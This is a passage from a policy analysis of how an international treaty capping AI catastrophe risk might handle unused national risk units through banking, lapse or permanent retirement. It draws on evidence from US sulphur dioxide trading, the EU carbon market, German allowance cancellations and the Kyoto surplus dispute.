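Paying interest in units would also be odd for this treaty. At 5% a year, the 74 units that C and D save annually would grow to about 429 by year six instead of 370, so states could use 59 units that the treaty never issued. The extra units arise because the formula discounts next year's harm by 5% relative to harm now. Governments that count a death next year the same as a death today would drop the factor $(1+i)$ for the harm, leaving $\theta = d_1/d_2$. One-for-one exchange is then correct whenever a unit's risk stays constant.

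Bornstein and Bedi would let companies bank surplus allowances for future periods but do not discuss an exchange rate. Their mathematical analysis leaves out banking because it covers only one year. A company weighs the performance it gains from more computation against the cost of each operation, $a$, and the price at which it could sell the allowance instead, $b$. It performs $(k/(a+b))^{1/(k+1)}$ operations, compared with $(k/a)^{1/(k+1)}$ without the scheme, where $k$ describes how performance improves with computation. Because $b$ is positive, the scheme reduces computation. The proof does not cover a company that computes less this year to compute far more next year.

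One-for-one exchange would also be more generous than it looks, because the scheme's allowances are amounts of electrical power. The computation a company may do equals its allowance divided by the power each operation needs. If chips become twice as efficient while a company is saving an allowance, that allowance will cover twice as much computation when the company uses it.

### Power plants that cut early

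The US sulphur dioxide programme gives the best evidence that holders will save allowances on a large scale. Its first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units. The second, from 2000, covered about 3,200 and was much stricter. Ellerman and Montero report in *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading* that the government issued 38.1 million allowances in the first phase, each for one ton, and that companies used 26.4 million and saved the remaining 11.65 million, about 30% of the total. Without the programme, the plants would have emitted about 48 million tons, so they cut emissions by roughly twice as much as the law required. In 2000 and 2001 they used 2.8 million of the saved allowances.

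Like many observers, Ellerman and Montero had thought companies saved too much. They tested this view by modelling how a cost-minimising industry would spread its cuts over the two phases, then comparing the result with what companies did. Companies had saved reasonably close to the efficient amount. Earlier critics had assumed too high a discount rate, which makes any saving look excessive.

Saving was responsible for only part of the early cuts. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) attribute about a third of them to railway deregulation, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. But they agree that the option to save brought cuts sooner than expected.

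The utilities saved allowances because they knew that allowances would be scarcer after 2000. States might not have that reason. If the AI cap rises steeply, as it does in *AI 2040*, units could become more plentiful and cheaper, and A and B would want to borrow rather than save. The utilities also had to burn cleaner coal or install equipment to free up their allowances, but D would have made no such effort to free up its 300 units. The carry-over of surplus units under the Kyoto Protocol raised the same problem.

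### When European companies could not save

The EU's carbon market did not let companies carry allowances from its 2005 to 2007 trial period into the next period. Governments had issued too many allowances. The National Audit Office's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2012) puts emissions over the three years at 6,093 million tonnes, well below the allocations, and only Italy, Spain, Slovenia and the UK exceeded theirs.

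Traders discovered the surplus in April 2006, when several countries published their emissions for 2005. The price of an allowance fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). The price recovered a little that month, but the surplus remained, and prices eventually fell to near zero, according to Agora Energiewende.

A surplus alone need not destroy the price of allowances. If companies could have kept their spare allowances for 2008, each would have been worth at least the price they expected then, minus interest. Because the allowances were about to expire, a company with more than it needed had almost nothing to gain from cutting another tonne of emissions. Alberola and Chevallier (2009), in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, found statistical evidence that French and Polish decisions to forbid banking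 between the two periods helped keep prices low. They add this to the usual explanations, such as excess supply.

One advantage of the ban was that companies could not use allowances left over from the first period to weaken the second period's cap, which the European Commission had tightened by reducing national allocations. Governments would face the same choice under an AI treaty if they set the first cap too high, which is likely when nobody has measured the risk before. With banking, the mistake would add to the permitted risk for years. If units lapse, the mistake lasts one year, but units are almost worthless towards the end of that year, so companies can afford to use them on even a trivial project.

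### A bank depends on the regulator's promise

Saving makes sense only if the holder expects the units to be worth something later. American utilities had 13 years to build up that confidence, and then lost most of what they had saved. Schmalensee and Stavins trace the price of a sulphur allowance through a series of rule changes:

| Date | What happened | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Annual government auction | $273 |
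| 2005 | Auction, as traders expected a much tighter cap | $703 |
| Later in 2005 | Peak | Over $1,200 |
| 11 July 2008 | A federal court struck down the tighter rule | From $315 to $115 in a day |
| 2009 | Auction | $70 |
| 2012 | Auction, after a new rule restricted trade between states | $0.56 |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had drawn up the tighter rule in 2005. It would have let companies use their saved allowances, which made those allowances look more valuable. Hurricanes and damaged railway lines also contributed to the peak. The court's ruling removed the expected scarcity. The replacement rule then required cuts within each state, so allowances from other states were of little help.

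The think tank Resources for the Future estimated that the changes had wiped out about $3 billion of allowances held by utilities, Power Magazine reported. By 2010 the allowance price was $5 or less, and Marron (2010) concluded in *The End of Cap and Trade?* that utilities had essentially no incentive to hold allowances or avoid emissions.

The EPA was responding to mounting evidence that fine particles from sulphur dioxide were far more harmful to health than Congress had assumed in 1990. The law gave the agency no power to tighten the cap, so it tried to do so by other means, and the courts and later rules destroyed the market. A regulator that guarantees the value of saved units gives up some of its freedom to act on new evidence of harm.

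The same point holds in Tarui's model. If the regulator has to fix the total number of bankable permits before it knows how harmful the pollution will be, the result is no better than a well-run scheme without banking, and it can be worse. Without banking, the regulator can learn more about the harm before deciding how many permits to issue for the second period. This matters a great deal for AI because estimates of what a unit represents could change with every new generation of models.

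Other models support banking, but they assume a different kind of ignorance. Hasegawa and Salant describe one by Yates and Cronshaw in which companies know their own costs and the regulator does not. In that model, saving is worthwhile if harm rises slowly with use compared with how fast the cost of cutting use rises. Feng and Zhao (2002), in *Alternative Intertemporal Permit Trading Regimes with Stochastic Abatement Costs*, find that banking does better the more costs vary from year to year. A treaty's secretariat would know little about either developers' costs or the danger. The uncertainty about danger seems more serious, because misjudging it could lead to a catastrophe, while misjudging costs wastes money.

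Tarui suggests letting the regulator revise the number of permits as it learns, which makes the value of saved permits uncertain. Resources for the Future's *The Mixed History of EPA Management of Banked Emissions Allowances* (2010) warns that changing the rules can increase emissions, because companies use up or dump their saved permits before they lose value. But national sulphur emissions kept falling even as the permit price collapsed. They reached 5.1 million tons in 2010, well below the cap of 8.95 million.

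An AI treaty might have no other rules to rely on. Suppose research in year six showed that a unit was twice as dangerous as governments had believed, and the members scheduled a vote on halving the value of saved units. If sales were legal, D would have a strong incentive to sell its 300 units before the vote, as would developers in A and B to use them immediately, even though the research had just shown that development should slow down.

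## The case for permanently retiring unused shares

If D had retired its units each year instead of saving them, it would not have 300 to sell before that vote. Of the three rules, only retirement lowers the permitted risk, which is why its supporters want it and A and B would resist it.

### Why states might leave part of a cap unused

A cap of 100 units limits the world's annual risk of catastrophe to 0.1%, but it does not require anyone to run that much risk. Few people would call a road wasted because drivers stay below the speed limit. Defenders of reallocation who see idle units as wasted benefits are assuming that governments set the cap well. It is probably too high, because A and B would have bargained for a generous one.

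Lowering the cap by negotiation would need A's and B's consent, but retiring D's units needs only D's. D would give up only the chance to sell its units or use them later. Governments can agree to issue more units if AI turns out to be safer than they feared, whereas they could not undo a catastrophe.

Retirement also gives some power to states that bear the danger but have no control over AI companies. State D has no AI industry to restrain, but if states can trade units, it can cut total use from 95 to 40 by retiring its 60, which reduces the risk to everyone by more than half.

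Retiring unused shares could lead A and B to leave the treaty. If C and D retired everything they didn't use, A and B would have 21 units for projects that need 90. To keep both in the treaty, drafters might have to limit how much of the cap other members can retire in a year.

### Who decides to retire a unit

The holder can retire its own units by asking the treaty's secretariat to delete them. A third party, such as a charity or another government, can also buy units and have them deleted if the treaty lets outsiders buy them. Or the treaty can make retirement automatic, so that on a fixed date the secretariat deletes any units a state has left.

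States could easily avoid an automatic rule, even though it looks the most reliable. If sales were legal, C and D would sell in August rather than lose their units in September, leaving the secretariat only the 5 units that A and B did not want. If the rule also cancelled a state's claim to future units, D would have the same reason to run pointless projects as under a permanent use-it-or-lose-it rule. Drafters could avoid the first problem by banning sales and the second by deleting only the current year's units.

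### How retirement differs from lapse

In a single year without transfers, the world uses 26 units whether the other 74 expire or the secretariat deletes them.

The results differ once units can be traded or demand grows. Under lapse, a unit remains valid until December, so D can sell it to A before then, and D receives a new one in January. Under full retirement, nobody can use the unit this year, and every later cap falls by one. The table shows total use today and after every state's demand quadruples, when A wants 200 units, B 160, C 20 and D still none.

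| Rule | Units used today | Units used after demand rises fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse, no transfers | 26 | 40 |
| Lapse, transfers allowed | 95 | 100 |
| D retires its 60, transfers allowed | 40 | 40 |
| C and D retire all 74 | 26 | 26 |

If only D retires its unused share, A and B buy all 14 of C's spare units. If C and D both retire theirs, total use stays at 26 regardless of demand. But C then wants 20 units and has only 5. D has also permanently given up its place in the industry, which is a lot to ask of a poor country that may want its own AI companies in twenty years.

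A milder version deletes only the current year's units, and the holder keeps its claim to new ones. If units can't be traded or saved, this achieves no more than letting them lapse. If they can be saved, it stops old units from building up, so states could use at most 100 units in year six instead of 470.

### Students and charities in the American sulphur market

Under the US sulphur dioxide programme, anyone could buy an allowance and keep it so that polluters could not use it. EPA's *Buying Allowances* told the public to try the annual auction, a broker or an environmental group that retired allowances, and said the effect on pollution was the same each way. One such group, the Clean Air Conservancy, sent donors a "Clean Air Certificate", which an EPA directory suggested as a gift.

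Retirements were small from the start. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Allowances*, the agency issued about 8.7 million allowances in 1995, of which 3.4 million went unused. Of these, private individuals and environmental groups retired about 36,000 (roughly 1% of the unused allowances and 0.4% of those issued), and brokers and power companies kept the rest.

The largest contributions came from companies. Pollution Online's *Case Study* reports that Niagara Mohawk, a power company, obtained 20,000 sulphur allowances from an Arizona utility in exchange for carbon dioxide reductions and donated them all. The Adirondack Council, a conservation group in New York State, had retired allowances for nearly 10,000 tons by the time it announced one legal settlement. Some of these allowances came from a power company and others from government enforcement and private lawsuits, so part of this supposedly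 voluntary retirement was a penalty.

Citizens who paid for allowances themselves could afford very few. EPA's *2008 SO2 Allowance Auction* shows that college groups and two charities bought 24 of the 125,000 allowances that companies could use immediately, for $11,044 in total. Winners paid what they had bid, and small buyers bid high to be sure of winning. Ithaca College's campaign paid $523 for each of its two allowances, when the lowest winning bid was $380.01.

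Small buyers could afford more SO2 allowances once the price had collapsed. In 2012, allowances that companies could first use seven years later cleared at $0.12, according to Evolution Markets' *Annual SO2 Allowance Auction Clears at Record Low*. A student group that raised money by selling bamboo plants and fish bought 774, according to the University of Tampa's *UT Students Buy Pollution Rights, Help Reduce Acid Rain* (2012). One student said this kept more than 700 tons out of the air, which is doubtful because national emissions were already millions of tons below the cap and nobody may have needed those allowances. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) lists 250,000 allowances for sale in March 2026 and no bids.

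Citizens may influence the size of a cap more than the number of units left under it. The World Bank's *Permits and participation* summarises a model by Malueg and Yates in which the presence of citizens in the market is enough to make industry less eager to lobby for too many permits. A and B might likewise gain less by demanding a high cap if D could retire the excess. But Sévi shows that citizens' purchases can leave society worse off when citizens are averse to risk or have mistaken expectations. Both conditions are likely with AI, where nobody has reliable estimates of the danger. A frightened public could therefore retire units that would have done more good than harm.

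### Germany's coal plants

Under EU law, a member state that closes power plants through its own policies may cancel some of the carbon allowances it would otherwise auction. Without cancellation, other companies could use the allowances that a closed plant no longer needs, which economists call the waterbed effect. According to ICAP's *Compare ETS*, the state can cancel allowances only up to the plant's average verified emissions over the five years before it closed.

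Cancellation is optional. Czapp, a commodity-market news site, reports that the regulation "strongly encourages" states to cancel and requires those that decline to give their reasons. Germany was the first to use the provision. Its own law goes further by requiring the government to cancel, according to the German Environment Ministry's *German government lays groundwork to cancel more emission allowances* (2025). Germany did not have to pass that law, but once it was in force, ministers could no longer decide each year whether to take the money instead.

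The energy company RWE closed one unit of its Neurath power station and the Frechen plant in 2022. Germany sent notice in December 2023 that it intended to cancel emissions allowances for these closures, according to the European Commission's *Notification by Germany of voluntary cancellation for plants closed in 2022* (2024). Czapp reported that Germany would cancel 12.3 million allowances by 2030, but that figure is a maximum. The latest notice, the Bundesregierung's *Mitteilung der freiwilligen Löschung von Zertifikaten* (2026), sets limits of 11 million for Neurath and 1.25 million for Frechen, and shows that Germany had cancelled only 514,000.

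Each year, officials calculate how many allowances Germany should cancel. They model the electricity market with the plants closed and with them still operating, and take the difference in emissions across the EU. They then subtract the allowances that the EU's Market Stability Reserve will remove by itself, and Germany cancels the remainder by auctioning fewer allowances between September and December.

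The modelled saving for 2023 was about 890,000 tonnes. Germany subtracted the reserve's share and cancelled 514,000 allowances in 2025, according to the German Environment Agency's *Germany cancels emissions certificates linked to coal-phase out* (2025). That was 0.5% of the 96.8 million it had planned to auction that year.

The saving for 2024 was 1.19 million tonnes. Argus Media's *Germany notifies EU of more ETS allowance cancellations* (2026) reported that Germany would cancel either 687,000 allowances or none, depending on the reserve. Under the German formula, it cancels none if the EU-wide surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million allowances, because the reserve then absorbs every allowance the closures free up. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* put the surplus at 1,023 million, so Germany should cancel none in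 2026. Its total would then remain at about 4% of the ceiling.

More cancellations may follow. Germany has notified the Commission about 14 plants that closed in 2024 and plans to start cancelling their allowances in 2027. In December 2026 the Bundestag's *Löschung von CO2-Zertifikaten für stillgelegte Kraftwerke* (2026) reported another notice, covering two coal plants. The Bundesregierung's *Mitteilung der freiwilligen Löschung von Zertifikaten* (2025) gives a cancellation ceiling of 4.17 million allowances for the Heyden plant, nearly five times its average annual emissions, so Germany evidently does not treat the five-year average as a limit on total cancellations.

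Germany passed up a much bigger opportunity. The think tank FÖS calculates in *Emissionszertifikate von stillgelegten Kohlekraftwerken* (2023) that the government could have cancelled up to 118 million allowances for plants that closed in 2021. Selling them could bring in up to €9.6 billion, while cancelling them could have avoided up to €23.3 billion of climate damage. The economy ministry, however, had said that the allowances for 2021 and 2022 were off the market and would eventually be deleted, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany deletes EU CO2 allowances freed up by coal exit*. The ministry may have been counting on the EU reserve. FÖS seems to be right that Germany did not use the national option for 2021, because a state must notify the Commission within a year of a closure and Germany's first notice covered only plants closed in 2022.

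### Other European cancellations and their scale

Small non-profit groups in Europe also collect donations to buy and cancel carbon allowances. The FÖS figures imply a price of about €81 per allowance, so €1,000 would remove about 12 tonnes from an EU cap of 1,386 million tonnes.

Sweden's case is closer to D's position. EU law gives each member state annual emission allocations for sectors outside the carbon market, such as road transport and farming. A state that emits less than its allocation can sell the surplus to one that emits more. In the years up to 2020, Sweden cancelled its surplus units instead of selling them. The EU as a whole did better than its 2020 target for those sectors, so there were few buyers and Sweden probably gave up little money.

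| Retirement | Units | Compared with | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and groups, 1995 | About 36,000 | 8.7 million issued | 0.4% |
| US colleges and charities, 2008 | 24 | 125,000 sold for immediate use | 0.02% |
| Tampa students, 2012 | 774 | Cap of 8.95 million | 0.009% |
| Germany, 2025 | 514,000 | EU cap of 1,386 million in 2024 | 0.04% |

These proportions are tiny, but the students had to pay for every ton, while D would receive 60% of the world's units for free. D's government alone could therefore retire a larger share than all of these groups together, if it were willing to forgo the money from selling its units.

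### Why a state would rather sell

Retirement is a public good because every country benefits, but only the country that retires a unit pays for it. Let $h$ be the expected harm to the world from using one more unit, $v$ the price A would pay for the unit, and $s$ the holder's share of world population. The world gains from retiring the unit whenever $h > v$, but if a catastrophe harms everyone alike, a government that counts only its own people gains only if $sh > v$.

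Suppose A would pay $1 billion for a unit, and a catastrophe would cost the world $150 trillion, more than a year of global output. Each unit is a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, so $h$ is $1.5 billion and the world would be better off without A's project. But D's people bear only 60% of that harm, or $0.9 billion, so D would sell the unit for $1 billion. A country with 1% of the world's people would bear only $15 million of the harm, so it would have an even stronger incentive to sell.

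Germany's 2021 closures fit this pattern. On the FÖS figures, cancelling the allowances would have produced benefits worth more than twice what selling them could have earned. But Germany has about 1% of the world's population, so if climate damage were spread evenly across people, its share of the benefit would be around €0.23 billion, compared with €9.6 billion in revenue.

AI could differ from carbon because the harm might be much larger. If governments valued the loss at $10,000 trillion, which is not absurd for human extinction, even a country with 1% of the population would break even by retiring a unit. But A, with 4% of the population, would then impose $4 billion of expected harm on itself by using the unit for a project worth $1 billion. It would have no reason to want the unit unless its government valued the loss far less than other governments did.

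### Pledges, payments and defaults

One remedy is a matching pledge, which worked on a small scale for the students. A class at Bates College in Maine had retired one sulphur permit a year, but a $1,200 challenge grant in 2004 spurred students to buy nine, according to Erudera News' *Grant Enables Bates College Students to Retire Pollution Permits* (2004). In Tampa, the student government matched the money the group raised.

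States could make similar promises to each other. With the same invented prices, D would lose up to $60 billion in sales by retiring its 60 units alone. Total use would fall by 55, from 95 to 40, sparing D's people $49.5 billion of expected harm, so D would decline. If C also agreed to retire its 14 units, total use would fall by 69. D's benefit would rise to $62.1 billion, slightly more than its lost sales, and C would gain $19.7 billion and lose at most $14 billion in sales.

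But C does better still if D retires its units and C sells. D's retirement also leaves fewer units for sale, so A and B would probably offer more for C's 14. The secretariat could prevent C from selling after D retires by holding both states' units and deleting them together. Two states could manage that, but a pledge among a hundred would be much harder to negotiate, because each could hope that the other ninety-nine would go ahead without it.

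Another option is to pay D to retire its units. D would need at least $10.5 billion to cover the gap between its lost sales and its own benefit. C's people would gain about $15.7 billion from D's retirement, so C could pay the whole sum and still be better off. If there were many small states, each would prefer that another paid. The fund would also have to avoid buying units that nobody was going to use. In the example, the first 5 units it retired would make no difference, because A and B want only 69 of the 74.

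The treaty could also make retirement the default, with the secretariat deleting a state's spare units on a set date unless its government had declared that it wanted to keep or sell them. This would retire units that governments had neglected, and having to declare publicly might embarrass a few ministers into giving up the rest. It would do little to stop a government that could earn $60 billion by making the declaration and selling its units. A domestic law like Germany's would be harder to get around, since ministers would have to persuade their parliament to repeal it before they could sell.

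## Would the unused shares have been used at all? Evidence from the Kyoto Protocol

Retiring a unit lowers the world's risk only if somebody would otherwise have used it. In the four-state example, A and B would buy 69 of the 74 spare units if they could, so most of the units C and D might retire would otherwise be used. But those figures are invented, and under a real treaty nobody would know in advance how many of the idle units others would use.

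A share can go unused because its holder held back, or because the limit was too high to affect the holder. B's government shows restraint if it turns down a profitable project and leaves 10 units unused. D's 60 units are idle because D never wanted any. Climate negotiators call a surplus like D's "hot air", meaning allowances that exist because a country's target was above what it would have emitted anyway.

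The distinction matters much more for deciding whether D deserves a reward than for the danger, because once A has bought a unit, A can run the same risky project whether or not the seller gave anything up. The effect on risk depends on whether there are buyers. The Kyoto Protocol is the closest precedent, since it gave allowances to countries, left some with enormous surpluses and led to years of argument about what to do with them.

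### Where the Kyoto surplus came from

The protocol gave each industrialised country an allowance for 2008 to 2012, counted in units of one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. The allowance equalled the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990, adjusted for its target and multiplied by five. In an example from Point Carbon's *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), a country that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 1990 and promised a 10% cut would receive 450,000 units.

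Russia and Ukraine promised only to keep their emissions at 1990 levels. Their economies collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and their emissions fell too. By the time governments negotiated the targets in 1997, emissions in both countries and in much of Central and Eastern Europe were already far below 1990 levels (Kollmuss 2013, *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*). These countries could meet their targets without any climate policy.

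Point Carbon's estimates for the whole period, made in 2012, give these surpluses:

| Holder | Surplus (million units) |
|---|---|
| Russia | 5,873 |
| Ukraine | 2,594 |
| Eleven other formerly communist countries | 2,380 |
| Western Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand | 2,293 |
| Total | 13,139 |

Other published figures are around 7 billion or less, mainly because they count fewer countries. Russia refused a target for the second period, 2013 to 2020, so it could not trade its surplus in that period. Without Russia, Point Carbon's total falls to 7.3 billion. Kollmuss reports 5.7 billion for the countries that took second-period targets. That figure excludes Japan and New Zealand and includes an EU surplus of 2.9 billion instead of 4.1 billion.

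Not all of the surplus was hot air. Emissions in many western European countries had fallen substantially since 1990, presumably in part because of policy. But Kollmuss also attributes part of the fall to the economic crisis, and a steelworks that closes in a recession frees up allowances without any decision to cut emissions.

### Unlimited saving and green sales

Article 3.13 of the protocol let a country add its whole surplus to its allowance for the next period. Countries could also sell units to others that were over their targets, but buyers were wary of hot air because paying for it would not have cut any emissions.

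Sellers responded with green investment schemes, in which the seller's government promised to spend the proceeds on cutting emissions or on other environmental benefits. All known sales took this form. The schemes had no formal rules and each contract set its own terms, so buyers had no general guarantee that each unit sold would cut emissions by a tonne. By mid-2012, governments and companies had agreed 56 deals for 314 million units, few compared with the 13 billion left over. The Czech Republic sold about a third of the 314 million, and Japanese companies were the largest group of buyers.

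The price fell from about €14 in autumn 2008 to below €2 by mid-2012. Some governments then refused to sell because the money would no longer pay for a credible green project.

The units once sold for €14, even though oversupply should have pushed the price close to zero. One reason is that few of the spare units were for sale. Russia stayed out for domestic political reasons, buyers insisted that sellers spend the money on green projects, and holders could keep their units for later. *Dealing with surplus emissions in the climate negotiations after Copenhagen* calculated that countries with a surplus would earn the most by selling only a limited part of it. A price well above zero for AI risk units could therefore mean either that units were scarce or that D was selling slowly.

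An AI treaty could copy the green schemes and make D spend its income on safety research or inspectors. That would do some good, but A would still run its project, and nobody could check whether the spending had removed as much risk as the project added.

### Proposals to limit the surplus

Countries most exposed to climate change feared that the old units would undermine the next round of targets. Kollmuss reports that 13 billion units would have been enough for countries with targets to avoid further emissions cuts until well after 2020. In May 2012 the Alliance of Small Island States, the African Group and Brazil each proposed a limit on the old units. UNFCCC's *Analysis of quantitative implications of options for addressing the surplus and carry-over* (2012) estimates the effects of these proposals.

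The small islands' proposal would have let a country use old units only if its new allowance was below its 2008 emissions, and only to cover 5% of the gap. The secretariat estimated that countries could have used at most 177 million of the 13.2 billion old units. The African Group's proposal would also have excluded countries whose new targets were above their 2008 emissions. Other countries could have used a small amount themselves and sold 2% of their reserve each year, giving half of the proceeds to a fund for adapting to climate change. The proposal would have left about 408 million units usable and cancelled any that remained after the second period.

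Brazil's proposal is the most relevant here because it tried to separate hot air from recent cuts. Let $A$ be a country's allowance for the five years, $E$ its actual emissions over those years and $E_{2007}$ its emissions in 2007. The country could keep

$$K = \min(A,\ 5E_{2007}) - E$$

units, or none if the result was negative. Suppose a country had an allowance of 500, emitted 80 in 2007 and emitted 350 in total from 2008 to 2012. Its surplus is 150. If it had carried on at its 2007 level, it would have emitted 400 and had 100 units to spare anyway, so Brazil's formula treats those 100 as hot air and lets the country keep 50.

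The UNFCCC estimated that about 1.3 billion units, a tenth of the surplus, would have passed this test. Even that figure probably overstates deliberate cuts, because the formula also counts a fall in emissions caused by the 2008 recession.

In August the three groups merged their ideas into a proposal from the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. In December, UNFCCC's *Quantitative implications of options for addressing the surplus and carry-over* (2012) estimated that this proposal would put 12.8 billion old units into a reserve and cancel up to 7.4 billion units of the new allowances. In one version of a compromise Switzerland offered, countries would keep 1.3 billion of their old national units and lose about 11.4 billion.

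### What governments agreed in Doha

The EU had been unable to settle its own position for three years because Poland opposed any change to the carry-over rules. It reached a compromise only in the second week of the Doha conference in December 2012, and the final deal was very similar. As Kollmuss explains it, the deal worked like this:

1. A country with a target for 2013 to 2020 kept all its old national units, but they went into a separate account called the previous period surplus reserve.
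2. After the period ended, the country could use its reserve to cover any emissions above its new allowance.
3. It could also buy units from other countries' reserves, up to 2% of its own first-period allowance.
4. A country without a new target, such as Russia, could not sell its surplus to countries that had one.
5. A new Article 3.7ter compared each country's new allowance with eight times its average annual emissions in 2008 to 2010. Any excess went to a cancellation account.

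Australia, Japan, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Norway and Switzerland declared that they would not buy old units to meet their new targets. The EU stated that its climate laws did not allow the use of old units. But Kollmuss notes that European companies could still carry over about 2 billion spare allowances from the EU carbon market, each backed by old Kyoto units.

Kollmuss illustrates Article 3.7ter with a country that emitted 1,500 tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target of 80% of that level. Its allowance for eight years is 9,600 units. It emitted 1,000 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2010, so it may use 8,000 units, enough for eight years at that rate, and loses the other 1,600.

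Under these rules, a stricter target could let a country use more of its reserve. If the same country emits 1,100 tonnes a year, it needs 8,800 units and is 800 short. But it can't use its reserve, because step 2 measures the shortfall against the original 9,600. With a stricter target of 1,000 tonnes a year, it could cover the whole gap from its reserve. Ukraine was in this position, and accepting a tougher target would have let it use its 2.6 billion old units.

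On paper, Article 3.7ter was severe. Kollmuss estimates that it would cancel 3.6 billion units and turn a second-period surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus accounted for 98% of the cancellations. The EU lost nothing because it applied the rule to its members as a group, so Romania's excess offset Spain's shortfall. Applied to each member separately, the rule would have cancelled 2.7 billion EU units. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether a bloc could pool its members' shares this way, because a group with one ambitious member and several idle ones could avoid retiring most of its unused shares.

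The deal also gave governments no clear procedure for permanently giving up their old surplus. In a technical paper on how to apply the new rules, the UNFCCC (2013) pointed out that they contained no provision for cancelling units in the reserve.

### Why the holders objected

Ukraine called its units "legitimately acquired sovereign property" and rejected any cancellation of them or limit on their use, although the protocol's members had agreed years earlier that the protocol created no entitlement to emit. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan also opposed Article 3.7ter, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs*.

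Russia and Ukraine had a reasonable complaint about the rule change, since they had joined a protocol that promised unlimited carry-over. Kollmuss expected countries with a surplus to keep asking for credit for their "past efforts". Their claim to that credit is weaker, because the fall in emissions, though real and accompanied by great hardship, was not an effort to protect the climate.

The better argument against Article 3.7ter was that emissions in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were rising, and the article would have tied them to their 2008 to 2010 level. Kollmuss gives projected shortages of 417 million units for Ukraine, 290 million for Kazakhstan and 94 million for Belarus. Belarus and Kazakhstan had no targets in the first period, so they had no surplus from it to use.

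The same rule would be much harsher for D. If an AI treaty cancelled everything above recent use, D's share would fall from 60 units to zero and C's from 19 to 5, while A and B would keep all of theirs. In effect, the treaty would then allocate shares by past use (grandfathering) instead of by population.

### Did the old units matter?

Researchers disagreed about how much the surplus could weaken later targets. The countries willing to join a second period had pledged to cut emissions to 18% to 28% below 1990 levels by 2020. *The impact of surplus units from the first Kyoto period* (den Elzen, Meinshausen and Hof, 2012) found that, with unlimited carry-over, those countries' emissions could return to what they would have been without the pledges. Letting countries use old units only at home would have reduced the problem but still seriously weakened the targets.

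Point Carbon expected the old units to make little difference before 2020. The new targets were so loose that the second period would have a surplus of 3.6 billion units on its own, and a market with 3.6 billion spare units behaves much like one with 16.2 billion. But under the toughest targets offered by the EU, Australia and New Zealand, there would be a shortage of 2 billion units, which the old surplus could cover six times over. Old units therefore have little effect while new targets are loose, but they can undo a later attempt to tighten them.

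*Impact of the Doha outcome on surplus emission allowances* (Chen, Gütschow and colleagues, 2013) modelled the final deal and found that developed countries' emissions in the second period could be 10–11% below 1990 levels, 4–5 percentage points lower than without the targets. That assumes countries outside the second period met their own targets at home. If those countries could trade units, emissions would be only 7–8% below 1990 levels.

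In that weaker case, most of the effect of the surplus rules came from Article 3.7ter. Without it, countries would have had more new allowances than they needed to cover their emissions until 2020, so the limits on old units would have achieved little. Similarly, deleting D's 300 saved units would not reduce risk if the treaty kept issuing more new units each year than countries wanted to use.

### What became of the surplus

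Article 3.7ter could affect only countries that took part. UNFCCC's *Final Compilation and Accounting Report for the second commitment period* lists 34 countries and the EU, but not Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan. Those three accounted for nearly all the expected cancellations, so the rule probably cancelled very few units. It did help keep their hot air away from other countries, but it left all three outside the second period's limits.

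A walkout by C and D would be similar, and it could do harm even though neither state uses much, because they would then be free to host projects from A and B without any limit. A developer can rent data centres in another country, whereas emissions from a Ukrainian power station stay on Ukraine's account.

The countries that stayed in had carried over 3.88 billion old units by September 2024, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2024). As a group, the EU, its members, the United Kingdom and Iceland did not need theirs. The European Commission's *Report on the additional period for fulfilling commitments under the Kyoto Protocol* (2023) puts their joint allowance for the second period at 37.6 billion tonnes and their emissions at 33.7 billion, which left about 10% of the new allowance unused. Norway and Switzerland, by contrast, had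 to use the protocol's trading and offset mechanisms to meet their targets, AirClim reports.

The EU returned 2.2 billion spare second-period units to its members and the United Kingdom in 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2023/1409* (2023) gives Romania the largest amount, 504 million. The units had little use, because no third period is expected and the Commission said that the EU would not ask to carry any over. Bulgaria asked anyway, and sent the UNFCCC a list of the units it wanted to keep for a later period.

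The status of Russia's surplus remained unresolved. In 2024 governments still disagreed about whether countries without second-period targets could carry units over, and the dispute was holding up the technical standards for the registries. The outcome for most of the Kyoto surplus was close to lapse, because the system that gave the units their value ended after governments had spent years negotiating limits on the surplus.

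### When retiring units changes nothing

Suppose some states hold $S$ spare units and other states want to use $M$ more units than they have. If the treaty allows transfers and every holder is willing to sell, the smaller of the two amounts gets used. When $S$ is larger than $M$, retiring the first $S - M$ units does not reduce use, because no state would have bought them. Each further unit retired reduces use by one.

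In the four-state example, $S$ is 74 and $M$ is 69, so retiring the first 5 units has no effect. In Point Carbon's estimate for the first Kyoto period, $S$ was 13,139 million and $M$ was only 11.5 million. Countries could have retired 99.9% of the surplus without changing emissions in that period, though those units would then have been unavailable in later periods.

Demand can depend on very few buyers. Before Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, it was expected to be 502.5 million units short, and its withdrawal removed 98% of the remaining demand. If A left the AI treaty, unmet demand would fall from 69 units to B's 23, and retiring the first 51 units would have no effect. But the world would be in more danger, because the treaty would no longer bind A.

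Growth in demand has the opposite effect. If A and B each wanted 10% more, their unmet demand would rise from 69 units to 78, which is more than the 74 available, so every retired unit would reduce use. Developed countries' emissions changed slowly, so the Kyoto surplus lasted more than a decade, but demand for AI projects could use up a surplus of 5 units within months. Surplus AI units are therefore much less likely to stay harmless than surplus carbon units were.

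### If negotiators expected shares to stay idle

Defenders of reallocation say that governments accepted the full risk when they signed the treaty. That may misread the cap. Suppose negotiators want a realised risk of $R$ and expect a fraction $u$ of the units to go unused. If they issue units worth a total risk of $X$, states will use $(1-u)X$. Setting this equal to $R$ gives

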